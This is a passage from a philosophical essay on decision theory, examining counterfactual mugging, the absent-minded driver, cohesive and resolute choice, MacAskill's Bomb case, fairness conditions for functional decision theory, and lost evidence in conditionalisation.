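This makes it less clear what "updating on everything" means for an agent who may be a simulation. *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* holds that plain conditionalisation cannot be the whole rule for self-locating beliefs, and gives an example against the most popular replacement, in which the agent conditionalises on what her evidence implies about the world and then works out where in it she must be. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in world 1 and 1/4 in each of worlds 2 and 3. She will soon see either a red light, which appears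 somewhere in worlds 1 and 2, or a green light, which appears somewhere in worlds 1 and 3. Whichever she sees, she rules out one world and her credence in world 1 rises to 2/3. Beforehand she will accept a bet that loses $3 in world 1 and wins $3 otherwise. Afterwards she will accept one that wins $2 in world 1 and loses $4 otherwise, so she is certain to lose $1 overall.

Halfers and thirders agree about counterfactual mugging if Omega simulates the agent only after heads, since she then gets one request however the coin lands. They disagree if Omega runs the simulation before the toss, because tails then involves two requests, one simulated and one real. A thirder gives each of the three possible requests a credence of 1/3, and values paying at 1/3 × 10,000 − 1/3 × 100 = 3,300. A halfer gives 1/2 to being the simulation in the heads case and 1/4 to each of the two tails possibilities, and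 values paying at 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/4 × 100 = 4,975.

Both pay, but if the prize were only $60, the plan to pay would be worth −$20 before the toss. A thirder would value paying at about −$13 and correctly refuse. A halfer would value it at 0.5 × 60 − 0.25 × 100 = $5 and pay. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves more generally that a thirder who chooses causally maximises her ex ante payoff whenever the payoffs from her separate choices add up. A causal halfer may fail to, because she gives too little weight to each waking in a world where she wakes often.

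### The absent-minded driver

The case for pairing thirder credences with causal choice goes back to *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997). A driver in a bar is planning her trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to her, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she takes neither, she will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she will not remember whether she has already passed another.

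If she plans to continue past each exit with probability p, her expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). This is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3.

Now she reaches an exit. On this plan she reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips, so a thirder's credence that this is the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose she reconsiders p, assuming that she would use the new value at any later exit too. Her expected payoff is now

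0.6 × [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4 × [p + 4(1 − p)],

which is highest when p is 1/3. She wants to change her plan, although her preferences are the same and she always knew that she would reach an exit.

The conflict disappears if she considers only her present act and expects to follow the original plan at the other exit. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. She is therefore indifferent and willing to randomise as planned. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent with thirder credences who reasons this way has no reason to depart from any ex ante optimal plan. A halfer would have a credence of 2/3 in being at the first exit, so she would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, and would abandon the plan.

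*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a forgetful agent as choosing a plan to maximise a polynomial, which for the driver is 4p − 3p². According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the plans that a causal thirder can accept are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of this kind of problem. Roughly, these are the plans that no small change would improve at a positive rate. They always include the best plan but can also include bad ones.

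Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view of how to resolve the paradox. They found it plausible to treat the driver's choice at the other exit as fixed, and also plausible to assume that it would match her choice at this one, but thought neither assumption universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are consistent.

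Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject the figure of 2/3. They distinguish six possibilities by combining the three destinations with two time periods. Seeing an exit rules out only the possibility that she took the first exit and it is now the second period. If she starts with equal credence in the two periods, conditionalising makes her expected payoff 2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. Milano and Perea argue that this is the only solution that protects her from a sure loss, and that it is time consistent despite appearances. However, judged from the bar, this plan is worth only about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for the usual plan. The two plans differ because conditionalising divides the payoff by 1 + p. The more likely she is to continue, the more likely she is to be seeing an exit, so her plan affects the probability of her evidence.

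They also offer a version in which ordinary conditionalising causes no trouble. The driver may be absent-minded at neither exit, one, or both, and she drives past any exit where she is absent-minded without making a decision. If she sees an exit, she learns that she is not absent-minded at both. Had she been absent-minded at both, she would have ended up at the motel whatever she planned, so ruling that out gives her no reason to change her plan. This is a neat solution to a slightly different problem, since the original driver notices every exit and has to decide what to do there.

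### Two simulations and one prize

Suppose that Omega asks for $101 after tails, and after heads runs two simulations and awards $100. Planning to pay loses 50 cents on average. A thirder has a credence of 2/3 that she is one of the simulations, so paying may seem worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33. If she played often and reasoned like this, Omega would take more and more of her money.

The calculation counts the prize twice. It assigns heads a higher credence because there are two simulations, then attributes the whole $100 to each. The value of one simulation's payment depends on how Omega combines the two simulations' answers. In the table, p is the probability with which the agent plans to pay.

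| Omega awards the prize if | Value of the plan before the toss | Best p | Values of p a causal thirder can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a simulation picked at random pays | −0.5p | 0 | 0 |
| both simulations pay | 50p² − 50.5p | 0 | 0, 0.505 and 1 |
| at least one simulation pays | 49.5p − 50p² | 0.495 | 0.495 |

If Omega picks a simulation at random, each simulation's payment adds only $50 to the expected prize. The expected value of paying is then 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 101, or about −33 cents, so the thirder correctly refuses.

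If both must pay, her choice depends on what she expects the other simulation to do. If she expects it to refuse, her payment can't win the prize, so she refuses too. If she is sure it will pay, her payment decides whether the real agent gets $100, and the figure of $33 is correct. She can therefore settle on always paying, which is a losing plan, or even on paying with probability 0.505, which is the worst plan. The objection succeeds here because thirder credences permit the best plan but don't rule out these worse ones.

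If one payment is enough, the best plan is to pay about half the time, which earns $12.25 on average. Similarly, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) finds that randomising may be best in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

An evidential decision theorist can avoid the double counting in another way. She assumes that all her copies will do as she does but keeps a halfer's credence of 1/2 in heads, so she values always paying at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 101 = −$0.50. The $33 figure comes from combining a thirder's credences with the assumption that both simulations will act alike. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* also studies evidential choice combined with a form of halfing.

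### Predictors without a simulation model

Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs can always lead a causal decision theorist to the ex ante optimal plan. They consider any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's plan, such as a predictor or a similar-minded twin, and describe this dependence with a function F. For example, if the agent's plan is to pay with probability p, and Omega awards the prize only when two simulations both pay, then F(p) = p².

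They prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce F exactly if and only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. In one example, a prisoner who cooperates with probability p believes that her twin will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The twin would behave this way if the twin ran three simulations of the prisoner and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Because the twin has to choose twice, there are six simulations and one real prisoner, so a prisoner who is a thirder has credence 6/7 that she is a simulation. She can then accept the best plan, which is to cooperate with probability about 0.88. But she can also accept never cooperating, or the worst plan, which is to cooperate with probability about 0.36.

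The function 4p(1 − p) has no such model. If Omega followed this function, it would always reward someone who pays half the time and never reward someone who always refuses. But however many times Omega simulated the person who pays half the time, she might refuse in every simulation, and Omega could not then distinguish her from someone who always refuses.

For a continuous F, Cooper and colleagues show that models with more and more simulations can approximate it, and that the best plans in these models approach the best plans in the original problem. If F is also differentiable, they can do without simulations. Their "Generalised Generalised Thirding" makes the agent's credence that she is at a given point proportional to

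(expected number of times the point occurs) × ρ,

where ρ is a weight large enough to reflect how strongly the behaviour there responds to small changes in her plan. When a simulation model exists, ρ can simply be the number of simulations. A causal decision theorist with these credences can always accept the ex ante optimal plan.

If F has jumps, a causal decision theorist may be unable to accept the best plan. Suppose Omega rewards only agents who would pay with a probability of exactly 1/2. Paying with that probability is then the best plan whether the prize is $10,000 or $20,000. But a causal decision theorist will randomise only if paying and refusing look equally good to her, so the value of influencing the forecast must exactly balance the cost of paying. If her credences don't depend on the size of the prize, this can't be true for both prizes. Cooper and colleagues prove a stronger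 result by constructing a single problem in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief lets a causal decision theorist accept the best plan. A reasonable theory here gives some credence to being any exact copy of oneself that might exist, treats one's act as affecting what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in a situation that is certain not to occur.

### A predictor that only reasons about her

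Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which identifies a mind by how it works rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and the agent could not tell whether she was the simulation. He therefore thinks that causal decision theory recommends taking one box from such a predictor. He had already made the point about consciousness in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly suggests that reliably predicting someone's choice is "you-complete", meaning that it requires what amounts to another copy of you.

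Even if this is right, counterfactual mugging needs a predictor only slightly better than chance. Neal describes predictors that could exist today, using statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and grades, and he recommends taking both boxes from them. Suppose Omega uses a method like this and is right 60% of the time. The plan to pay is worth $2,950 and the plan to refuse $2,000. But after tails, an agent who knows how Omega works is certain that she is real and that paying will lose her $100, so the best plan still conflicts with what is best given her posterior.

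Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps she should treat anything certain to act as she does as an exact copy of herself. They also allow her to give credence to being something with different observations, because otherwise trivial differences would matter. For example, if twin prisoners wear shoes of different colours, each can look down and see which twin she is, and causal choice may then no longer support the best plan.

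But then we can no longer claim that she has fully updated. Just as a twin who has seen her own shoes has evidence about which twin she is, an agent reading Omega's request has evidence that she is not an unconscious calculation. The proposal also makes her less accurate if Omega's calculation has no beliefs. In that case, only the real agent ever has a credence in "I am Omega's prediction", and the claim is false whenever she considers it, so a credence of 0 is always more accurate than 0.5. It seems better to treat these credences, like Hanany and Klibanoff's weights, as a device for representing how her plan affects her payoffs.

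Garrabrant's card game raises the same difficulty. Alice can be sure that she is the one holding the low card, and that hiding it will cost her 25 cents, unless Bob's reasoning about her somehow creates a second conscious Alice.

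## Whether a decision rule can be faulted for refusing to pay

An agent who is certain that she is real and that the coin landed tails will lose $100 if she pays Omega and nothing if she refuses, so she will refuse if she chooses by her posterior. The argument that she is following a bad rule has three premises.

1. A rule of choice is at fault if its followers carry out a plan that is worse ex ante than another plan they could have carried out.
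2. In counterfactual mugging, agents who choose by the posterior carry out the plan of refusing, which is worth $4,950 less ex ante than the plan of paying.
3. They could have carried out the plan of paying.
4. So choosing by the posterior is at fault.

The argument does not fault her credences, since she could conditionalise on "tails" and still pay. Some defenders of refusal deny that the better plan was available to her. Others deny that a loss calculated from her position before the toss matters to her now, or that the merits of a plan determine whether a single act is rational.

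### Satan's Apple and the ability to bind oneself

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) is the best-known attempt to excuse the rule. In its main example, which involves no predictor and no new evidence, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has answered every offer within two minutes. In Meacham's retelling, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, at a utility of −10.

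Suppose Eve is sure that her answer to one offer will not influence her answers to the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, God will expel her whether or not she takes the first. If she is going to take only finitely many others, taking the first will not get her expelled. Either way she gains 1/2 by taking the first piece, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing everything, or nearly 1 by stopping after a hundred pieces.

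Resolving to stop after the first million pieces would not help Eve, because she would have the same reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should reason likewise. They think Eve makes no irrational choice, and that there are no further norms for criticising a sequence of rational choices. She lacks the ability to bind herself, which would let her commit at the start to taking some finite number of pieces.

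The same defence can be made in counterfactual mugging. If an agent heard about the game before the toss and could affect Omega's forecast by binding herself to pay, she would do so. On this view, an agent who refuses to pay is unfortunate because she never had that chance.

However, Eve can't carry out a good plan with any single choice. She needs infinitely many later choices to go along with it, and there is no best plan to aim for, since one more piece would always improve on any finite number. The agent facing Omega can carry out the best plan with one choice, by handing over $100, so it is much harder to say that she is unable to. On the other hand, Eve ends up outside Eden, while an agent who refuses to pay after tails keeps her money. Satan's Apple is therefore better evidence that standard decision theory can lead someone into an actual disaster, but it gives less support to excusing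 an agent who has only one choice to make.

Philosophers have not settled how to judge Eve. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like her are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that drains their money, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. It examines binding as one of several possible solutions.

### The Binding Principle and Meacham's reply

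Meacham generalises this defence into the *Binding Principle*, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle needs a small restriction, because otherwise it would protect a perverse theory on which people should maximise expected utility when they can bind themselves and minimise it when they cannot.

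He rejects the principle by comparing it with an older excuse for causal decision theory. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city weeks ago using a very reliable forecast of where the man would be. Any evidence that he will go to Aleppo is evidence that he would live longer in Damascus, and vice versa. A causal decision theorist therefore regrets either choice as soon as he makes it. Some defenders replied that this instability would disappear if the man could let a coin decide. But if Death cannot predict the coin, the man now has an even chance of surviving, whereas before he had almost none. That is a different problem, so doing well in it doesn't excuse a theory for doing badly in the original.

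Giving an agent the option of binding herself changes her problem in the same way. The claim that she would have done well if she could have bound herself is about a different situation from the one she faces. Omniscience would also be useful, as Meacham remarks, but we do not overlook a theory's bad results for people who lack it.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, makes a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker. If the traveller could charm anybody into doing what she wanted, the driver would rescue her even if he foresaw that she wouldn't pay. But he leaves other travellers in the desert because he expects them not to pay, not because they lack charm.

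Meacham accepts the more modest principle that if *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then failing to avoid it doesn't count against any particular rule. But this doesn't help standard decision theory, because he can describe a rule that avoids the bad results without binding.

It is still somewhat unclear what an agent "could" have done. In the comments on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique from June 2026, one participant imagines a person who cannot bind himself but can decide to follow a different decision theory. Another asks why he can make that decision if he cannot bind himself in any other way. If adopting a theory fixes what he will do later, it is a kind of binding. This is a good objection to blaming the agent for not having adopted a better theory in advance. It is a weaker objection to someone who claims only that the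 agent can pay when Omega asks.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule tells an agent to perform the act that she would have wanted to bind herself to perform. He calls it *cohesive decision theory*. A *comprehensive strategy*, in his terms, is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts open to her at the time. Let ic be her initial credences and iu her initial utilities. The cohesive expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS is

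CoEU(CS) = the sum, over all possibilities w, of ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

The colon is the same placeholder as in Meacham's formula for acts, so the theory has a causal and an evidential version. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her current problem. If there is no highest value, as in Eve's case, Meacham lets her choose a strategy whose value is close enough to the upper limit, so she may stop after a hundred pieces.

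Suppose the agent initially had a small credence q that Omega would one day play Nesov's game with her. The strategy of paying after tails is then worth q × 4,950 more than the strategy of refusing. This difference is positive however small q is, provided that she gave no comparable credence to games that penalise people for being willing to pay. So she need not have foreseen the game or resolved what to do in it.

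The rule doesn't ignore what she has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to different credences.

According to Meacham, several people objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that the complaint is ambiguous. If "reasonable" means "maximises expected utility in the standard way", the objector has assumed standard decision theory, which is the view in dispute. If it means "what cohesive decision theory prescribes", an agent who follows cohesive decision theory is doing what is reasonable by her current credences. The objector might instead be asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory. Meacham answers that we are justified in believing it to the extent that it gives the intuitively right verdicts, and he thinks it is arguably more appealing than standard decision theory in several respects.

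He also describes a version that depends only on the agent's present state of mind. It uses her current utilities u, and it averages over the initial credences ic₁, ic₂ and so on that she thinks she might have had:

CoEU₂(CS) = the sum, over all i, of cr(icᵢ) × [the sum, over all w, of icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w)].

An agent can follow this version without remembering her initial credences. It also shows that a rule based only on her current credences and utilities can still prescribe paying.

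The reply about reasonableness is fair, but it relies entirely on verdicts about cases, and Meacham admits that some of those are awkward. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent. Or suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will drink if she goes in. Cohesive decision theory recommends that she go in, because the strategy of going in and not drinking has the best results. Meacham does not endorse the theory, and he allows that some form of standard decision theory may be the most plausible overall.

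It is also unclear which credences count as initial. An agent's actual first credences seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Greene objects that such an agent would not know what day it was. In his version of Parfit's hitchhiker, rescue is worth $1,000,000, the driver asks for $1,000, and he forecasts on 1 July 2013 whether she will pay. A plan to pay can help cause her rescue only if she adopts it before that date. If the driver's forecasts are nearly perfect, she should therefore pay only if her initial credence that it is still before 1 July exceeds 0.001. If he asked for more than $500,000, even a credence of 0.5 would be too low. Greene thinks it arbitrary for her choice to depend on her initial credence about the date. His objection seems to affect only the causal version, since on the evidential version a strategy of paying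 is good evidence of a favourable forecast whatever day she considers it.

### Resolute choice

Cohesive decision theory is one of several theories that assess an act by the plan it belongs to. According to Greene, David Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. This leaves open which earlier time matters. The hitchhiker does best to plan on paying just before the driver reads her face, but to plan on keeping the money just afterwards.

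Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice ties the standpoint to a resolution the agent has made. A resolute chooser identifies the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution. This works for a hitchhiker who thinks ahead. It also gives Eve a firmer answer than Meacham's cohesive decision theory does, because if she has resolved to stop at some point, she is obliged to stop there, whereas Meacham's theory only permits it.

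But Nesov's agent hears about the game only after the toss. She has made no resolution, so she refuses to pay under resolute choice, just as she would under standard decision theory. Greene considers this a general weakness of theories that require an actual commitment, since their followers do badly whenever a forecast takes them by surprise. He notes that McClennen left open whether one could act on a resolution one *would* have made, but did not develop the idea.

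Greene proposes *inceptive maximisation*, the view that an agent should perform an act if it belongs to a plan that would have maximised expected utility at the beginning. He considers the beginning of her life as one option for this starting point. If a predictor made its forecast before she was born, a causal version of the proposal would need an earlier starting point.

Inceptive maximisation has the agent plan as if from an earlier time, but with what she now knows about her situation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a traveller who later learns that the driver was a poor judge of faces may take this into account. In counterfactual mugging, if the agent imagines planning at the beginning of her life for a game in which the coin *will* land tails, paying still loses $100. To justify paying, she has to ignore the result of the toss as well as plan from an earlier time. A supporter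 of acting on earlier plans could therefore pay the driver and still refuse Omega. The driver's forecast depends on her plan, even though it comes before her choice, whereas no plan of hers affects how the coin lands.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Philosophers challenge those who take both by asking "why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper defended causal decision theory by replying that if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it richly, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis gave a similar reply.

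Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows that a causal decision theorist can consistently dismiss the other side's wealth, but gives nobody else a reason to do so. Greene argues that it also misdescribes the predictor, who doesn't care whether the agent is rational. A causal decision theorist who expected to feel terrible guilt about cheating the driver would rationally pay him, so the driver would rescue her. If she were likely to keep the money anyway, which would be irrational, the driver would leave her behind.

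Omega likewise gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid after tails, whether their reason was conviction, timidity or an arithmetic mistake.

The challenge can count against evidential decision theory too. Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius (2008) in which two baseball teams play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist backs the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She expects to lose $7 over the series, while a causal decision theorist always backs the Yankees and expects to win $7.

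This example is closely related to the question of choosing by the posterior. If the evidential decision theorist used her prior to compare complete plans, she would back the Yankees too. As in counterfactual mugging, a true announcement leads her away from her best plan, but here she actually loses the money.

Among agents whose coin landed tails, however, those who refuse are richer, so they can ask the same question of those who pay. The challenge therefore doesn't settle whether the agent should pay, because she and her critic disagree about whether the games in which the coin landed heads still matter once she knows that her coin landed tails.

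### A standpoint that nobody occupied

One can also defend refusal by conceding that the plan of paying is better ex ante but denying that this matters to the agent. She learned of the game and its result at the same time, so the loss falls on an imaginary earlier self. DiGiovanni appeals to the time-slice view, on which even a real earlier self would have no special authority over her.

This seems right about an agent who has been certain of "tails" for as long as she has had credences. Meacham considers a parallel version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's initial credences already include the contents of the box. She never expects that taking one box would make her rich, so nobody can accuse her of knowingly passing up riches. But Nesov's agent would have given heads a credence of 0.5 if someone had described the game to her a minute before Omega arrived. She already had the credences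 needed to compare the plans, and only lacked an occasion to do so.

This defence of choosing by the posterior also weakens much of the case for having that posterior. Brown's argument, the Dutch strategy argument and the argument from expected accuracy all assess an updating plan from a standpoint before the evidence arrives. A dealer who never thought about a painting until she read its test report did not occupy that standpoint either. If ex ante losses are irrelevant to people like her, those arguments give her no reason to conditionalise on the report. She would have to rely on something like Pettigrew's later argument, which counts accuracy only in the states that her evidence leaves open.

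### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents the hardest case for anyone who judges acts by plans. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast her choice and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the forecast was "right". The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that she forecast "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another predictor.

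Suppose an agent plans to take the left box even after reading such a note. A predictor who foresees this leaves the box empty, so she almost always pays nothing, and she dies with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Planning to take the right box costs her $100 almost every time. Taking the left box is therefore the better plan unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. According to MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory recommends the left box, and an agent who follows it after reading the note burns to death to save $100.

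He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. This also rules out paying Omega after tails, since she then knows that paying costs $100 and brings her nothing. The principle is hard to reject in Bomb, where violating it has much worse consequences than losing $100.

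Bomb doesn't depend on its tiny error rate. If the predictor erred once in a million cases and the agent valued her life at $10 million, the plan to take the left box would have an expected cost of $10, still far below the $100 for the right box. But the horror of burning probably affects our judgement. Suppose the left box instead carries a $1,000 fine whenever the predictor forecasts "right", and the predictor errs 1% of the time. The plan to take the left box now saves about $90 on average, but an agent who sticks to it after reading the note ends up $900 worse off than if she had taken the right box. Her choice looks stubborn rather than mad, which suggests that Bomb is persuasive partly because its stakes are so high. Someone who thinks she chooses wrongly even with these lower stakes is objecting to the plan-based standard itself.

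In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches the same verdict with an example about blackmail instead of a bomb. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory advises the victim to refuse, because a blackmailer would probably have left alone someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

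Defenders of the plan-based standard first ask what the predictor simulated. As a commenter on MacAskill's essay observes, the simulated agent may have seen no bomb in the left box. The agent can then plan to take the left box if it is empty and the right box if the left holds a bomb. The predictor will almost always leave the left box empty, and in the rare case of an error the agent pays $100 and lives. The best plan and the best act then agree. They conflict only if the predictor forecast what she would do after seeing the bomb or reading the note. The observation clarifies the case but doesn't resolve it, because MacAskill's description leaves open what the predictor simulated and he could easily add that detail.

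Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, accepts the conflict and defends taking the left box. He thinks that a well-posed decision problem needs a definite account of how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by their expected utility under the probabilities that account gives. In Bomb, an agent who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb there. Demski compares the objection that she now faces one to complaining about an excellent bet because you happened to lose. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes a similar comparison with people who boarded a plane that crashed.

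These analogies leave out what makes Bomb difficult, which is that the agent can still save herself. A gambler who has lost has no further choice to make, and neither does a passenger in a falling plane. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who could still buy a parachute for $100 but declines because declining was part of a plan with excellent odds. It may have been wise to become someone who would decline, if that somehow kept planes in the air, but the analogies don't show whether she should decline now.

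*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a reply from August 2025, denies that the agent in Bomb knows she will burn. It uses the simulation argument to claim that she may be the predictor's simulation, and that if the simulation takes the left box, the real agent finds it empty.

As in counterfactual mugging, this works only if the agent can't tell whether she is real. One commenter on the reply removes that uncertainty by imagining a predictor who analyses her brain without simulating her. Planning to take the left box is still best in that case. A commenter on MacAskill's essay adds that a purely selfish agent could take the right box even if she were unsure whether she was real, since taking the left one kills her if she is real and gains her nothing if she is not.

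Commenters on the 2025 reply also dispute whether functional decision theory recommends the left box. One of them models a predictor who leaves a note only occasionally and whose error rate doesn't depend on the agent's plan. The best plan is then to take the right box if the note says the left one holds a bomb. Such models show that many versions of Bomb don't count against the theory. But if the predictor forecasts how the agent will respond to the note itself, the best plan is still to take the left box.

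### Acts and the people who perform them

MacAskill thinks we can keep the appeal of judging plans without judging acts by them. We can assess acts, characters, rules and dispositions separately, each by its own expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. In Nesov's game, it is good to be someone who would pay Omega, but rational to refuse when asked. Someone with the better disposition will pay after tails, which is irrational, but she does so because of a disposition that was rational to have.

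The difficulty for this view is that it makes a rule of choice recommend against its own adoption. Meacham calls a rule *self-recommending* if it ranks the strategies its followers carry out among the best. He doesn't expect a rule to be self-recommending for an agent who thinks she will forget things, change her values or fail to follow the rule. But even for agents who expect to conditionalise, keep the same utilities and follow the rule, evidential decision theory is not self-recommending when Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and causal decision theory is not self-recommending in Satan's Apple. Choosing by the posterior is not self-recommending in counterfactual mugging either. Before the toss, an agent who can influence the forecast would rank paying above refusing, even though her own rule will later lead her to refuse.

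Demski takes this as a reason to prefer a theory on which the best act is always the one the best plan prescribes. But a rule can be true even if it implies that people should not adopt it. An act might be the best one available even if being disposed to perform it has bad effects because other people predict it. That implication counts against the rule only if an agent must use the same standard to choose a plan and, later, an act. The agent in counterfactual mugging can reasonably ask why she must, because she now knows something that nobody choosing the plan would have known.

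### What makes a problem a fair test

If a government tortured everyone who believed functional decision theory, its believers would do badly, but this would hardly refute the theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* explains that such cases prove nothing, because for every being who puts $1,000,000 in a box only for users of causal decision theory, we can imagine another who does so only for users of functional decision theory. The two cases are symmetrical, so no theory could do well in both.

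Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem, including what she would have done in circumstances that didn't arise, and not on how she reasons. In terms of plans, the payoff in a state w may be any function u(w, π) of her plan π, so two agents with the same plan receive the same payoff in the same state.

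Counterfactual mugging passes this test, because Omega rewards everyone who would pay, whatever theory they hold. Bomb also passes if the predictor responds only to what the agent would do. One reply to the 2025 essay calls Bomb unfair because almost nobody who would take the left box ever faces the bomb. But a rare problem can still be fair, and the test gives no reason to accept the verdict about Omega while ignoring the one about the bomb.

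Schwarz's Procreation case may be an objection to functional decision theory, but it isn't an objection to judging an agent by her own plan. In the case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than never have existed, so according to Schwarz the theory recommends that he have children. But his existence depends on what the theory recommended to his father, which is not part of his own behaviour in the problem.

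Schwarz also doubts that anyone can state the fairness condition neutrally. A causal decision theorist may say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. The formula u(w, π) doesn't settle this dispute, because it doesn't specify what belongs to the state w. If Omega's forecast is part of the state, paying costs $100 in every tails state and makes no difference in any heads state, so refusing is at least as good in every state. If the forecast instead varies with the plan, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing.

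Demski prefers single-player games whose structure fixes how forecasts depend on plans. This removes the vagueness about fairness and makes the best plan well defined. To follow that plan, an updateless agent drops the requirement that each part of a plan also be best from the point where that part begins. But the agent who hears "tails" and keeps her $100 relies on that requirement.

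## Cases against conditionalisation as a rule for belief

Both sides of the dispute about paying Omega can accept that conditionalising produces the right credence. Other critics argue that the rule can produce the wrong credences, whether or not anybody acts on them, because it works only under conditions that people often fail to meet. The agent must learn some proposition with certainty. That proposition must come from an evidence partition, and she must have given it positive credence beforehand. She must also have already thought of every relevant hypothesis, and she must keep the evidence she has.

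### Lost evidence

Frank Arntzenius described a well-known case of lost evidence in 2003. A traveller will go to Shangri-La through the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, the guardians of Shangri-La will replace her memories of the voyage with false memories of mountains as she arrives. She knows all this in advance. If the coin lands heads, she sees the mountains on the way and is certain of heads. Once she arrives she still remembers mountains, but she would remember them after tails too, so Arntzenius thinks her credence in heads should fall to 1/2.

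Conditionalisation cannot produce this fall, because if P(heads) is 1, then P(heads given E) is also 1 for every E with positive probability. Nobody has tampered with this traveller's memory, but she can no longer rule out that someone has.

One repair is to conditionalise a different set of credences. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, calls them *ur-priors* and finds versions of the idea going back to the 1950s. The agent's credence in any claim H should be

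cr(H) = up(H given E),

where up is her ur-prior and E is all the evidence she has now. On the road, her evidence includes the sight of the mountains, which makes heads certain. In Shangri-La, her evidence is only that she seems to remember mountains. She was sure to have that evidence either way, so her credence in heads is 1/2.

The old rule is a special case of the new one. If the agent's total evidence was E₁ and she then learns E₂, conditionalising her old credences on E₂ gives her a credence in H of up(H given E₁ and E₂), which is what the new rule requires. The two rules differ only when she loses evidence or has made a mistake.

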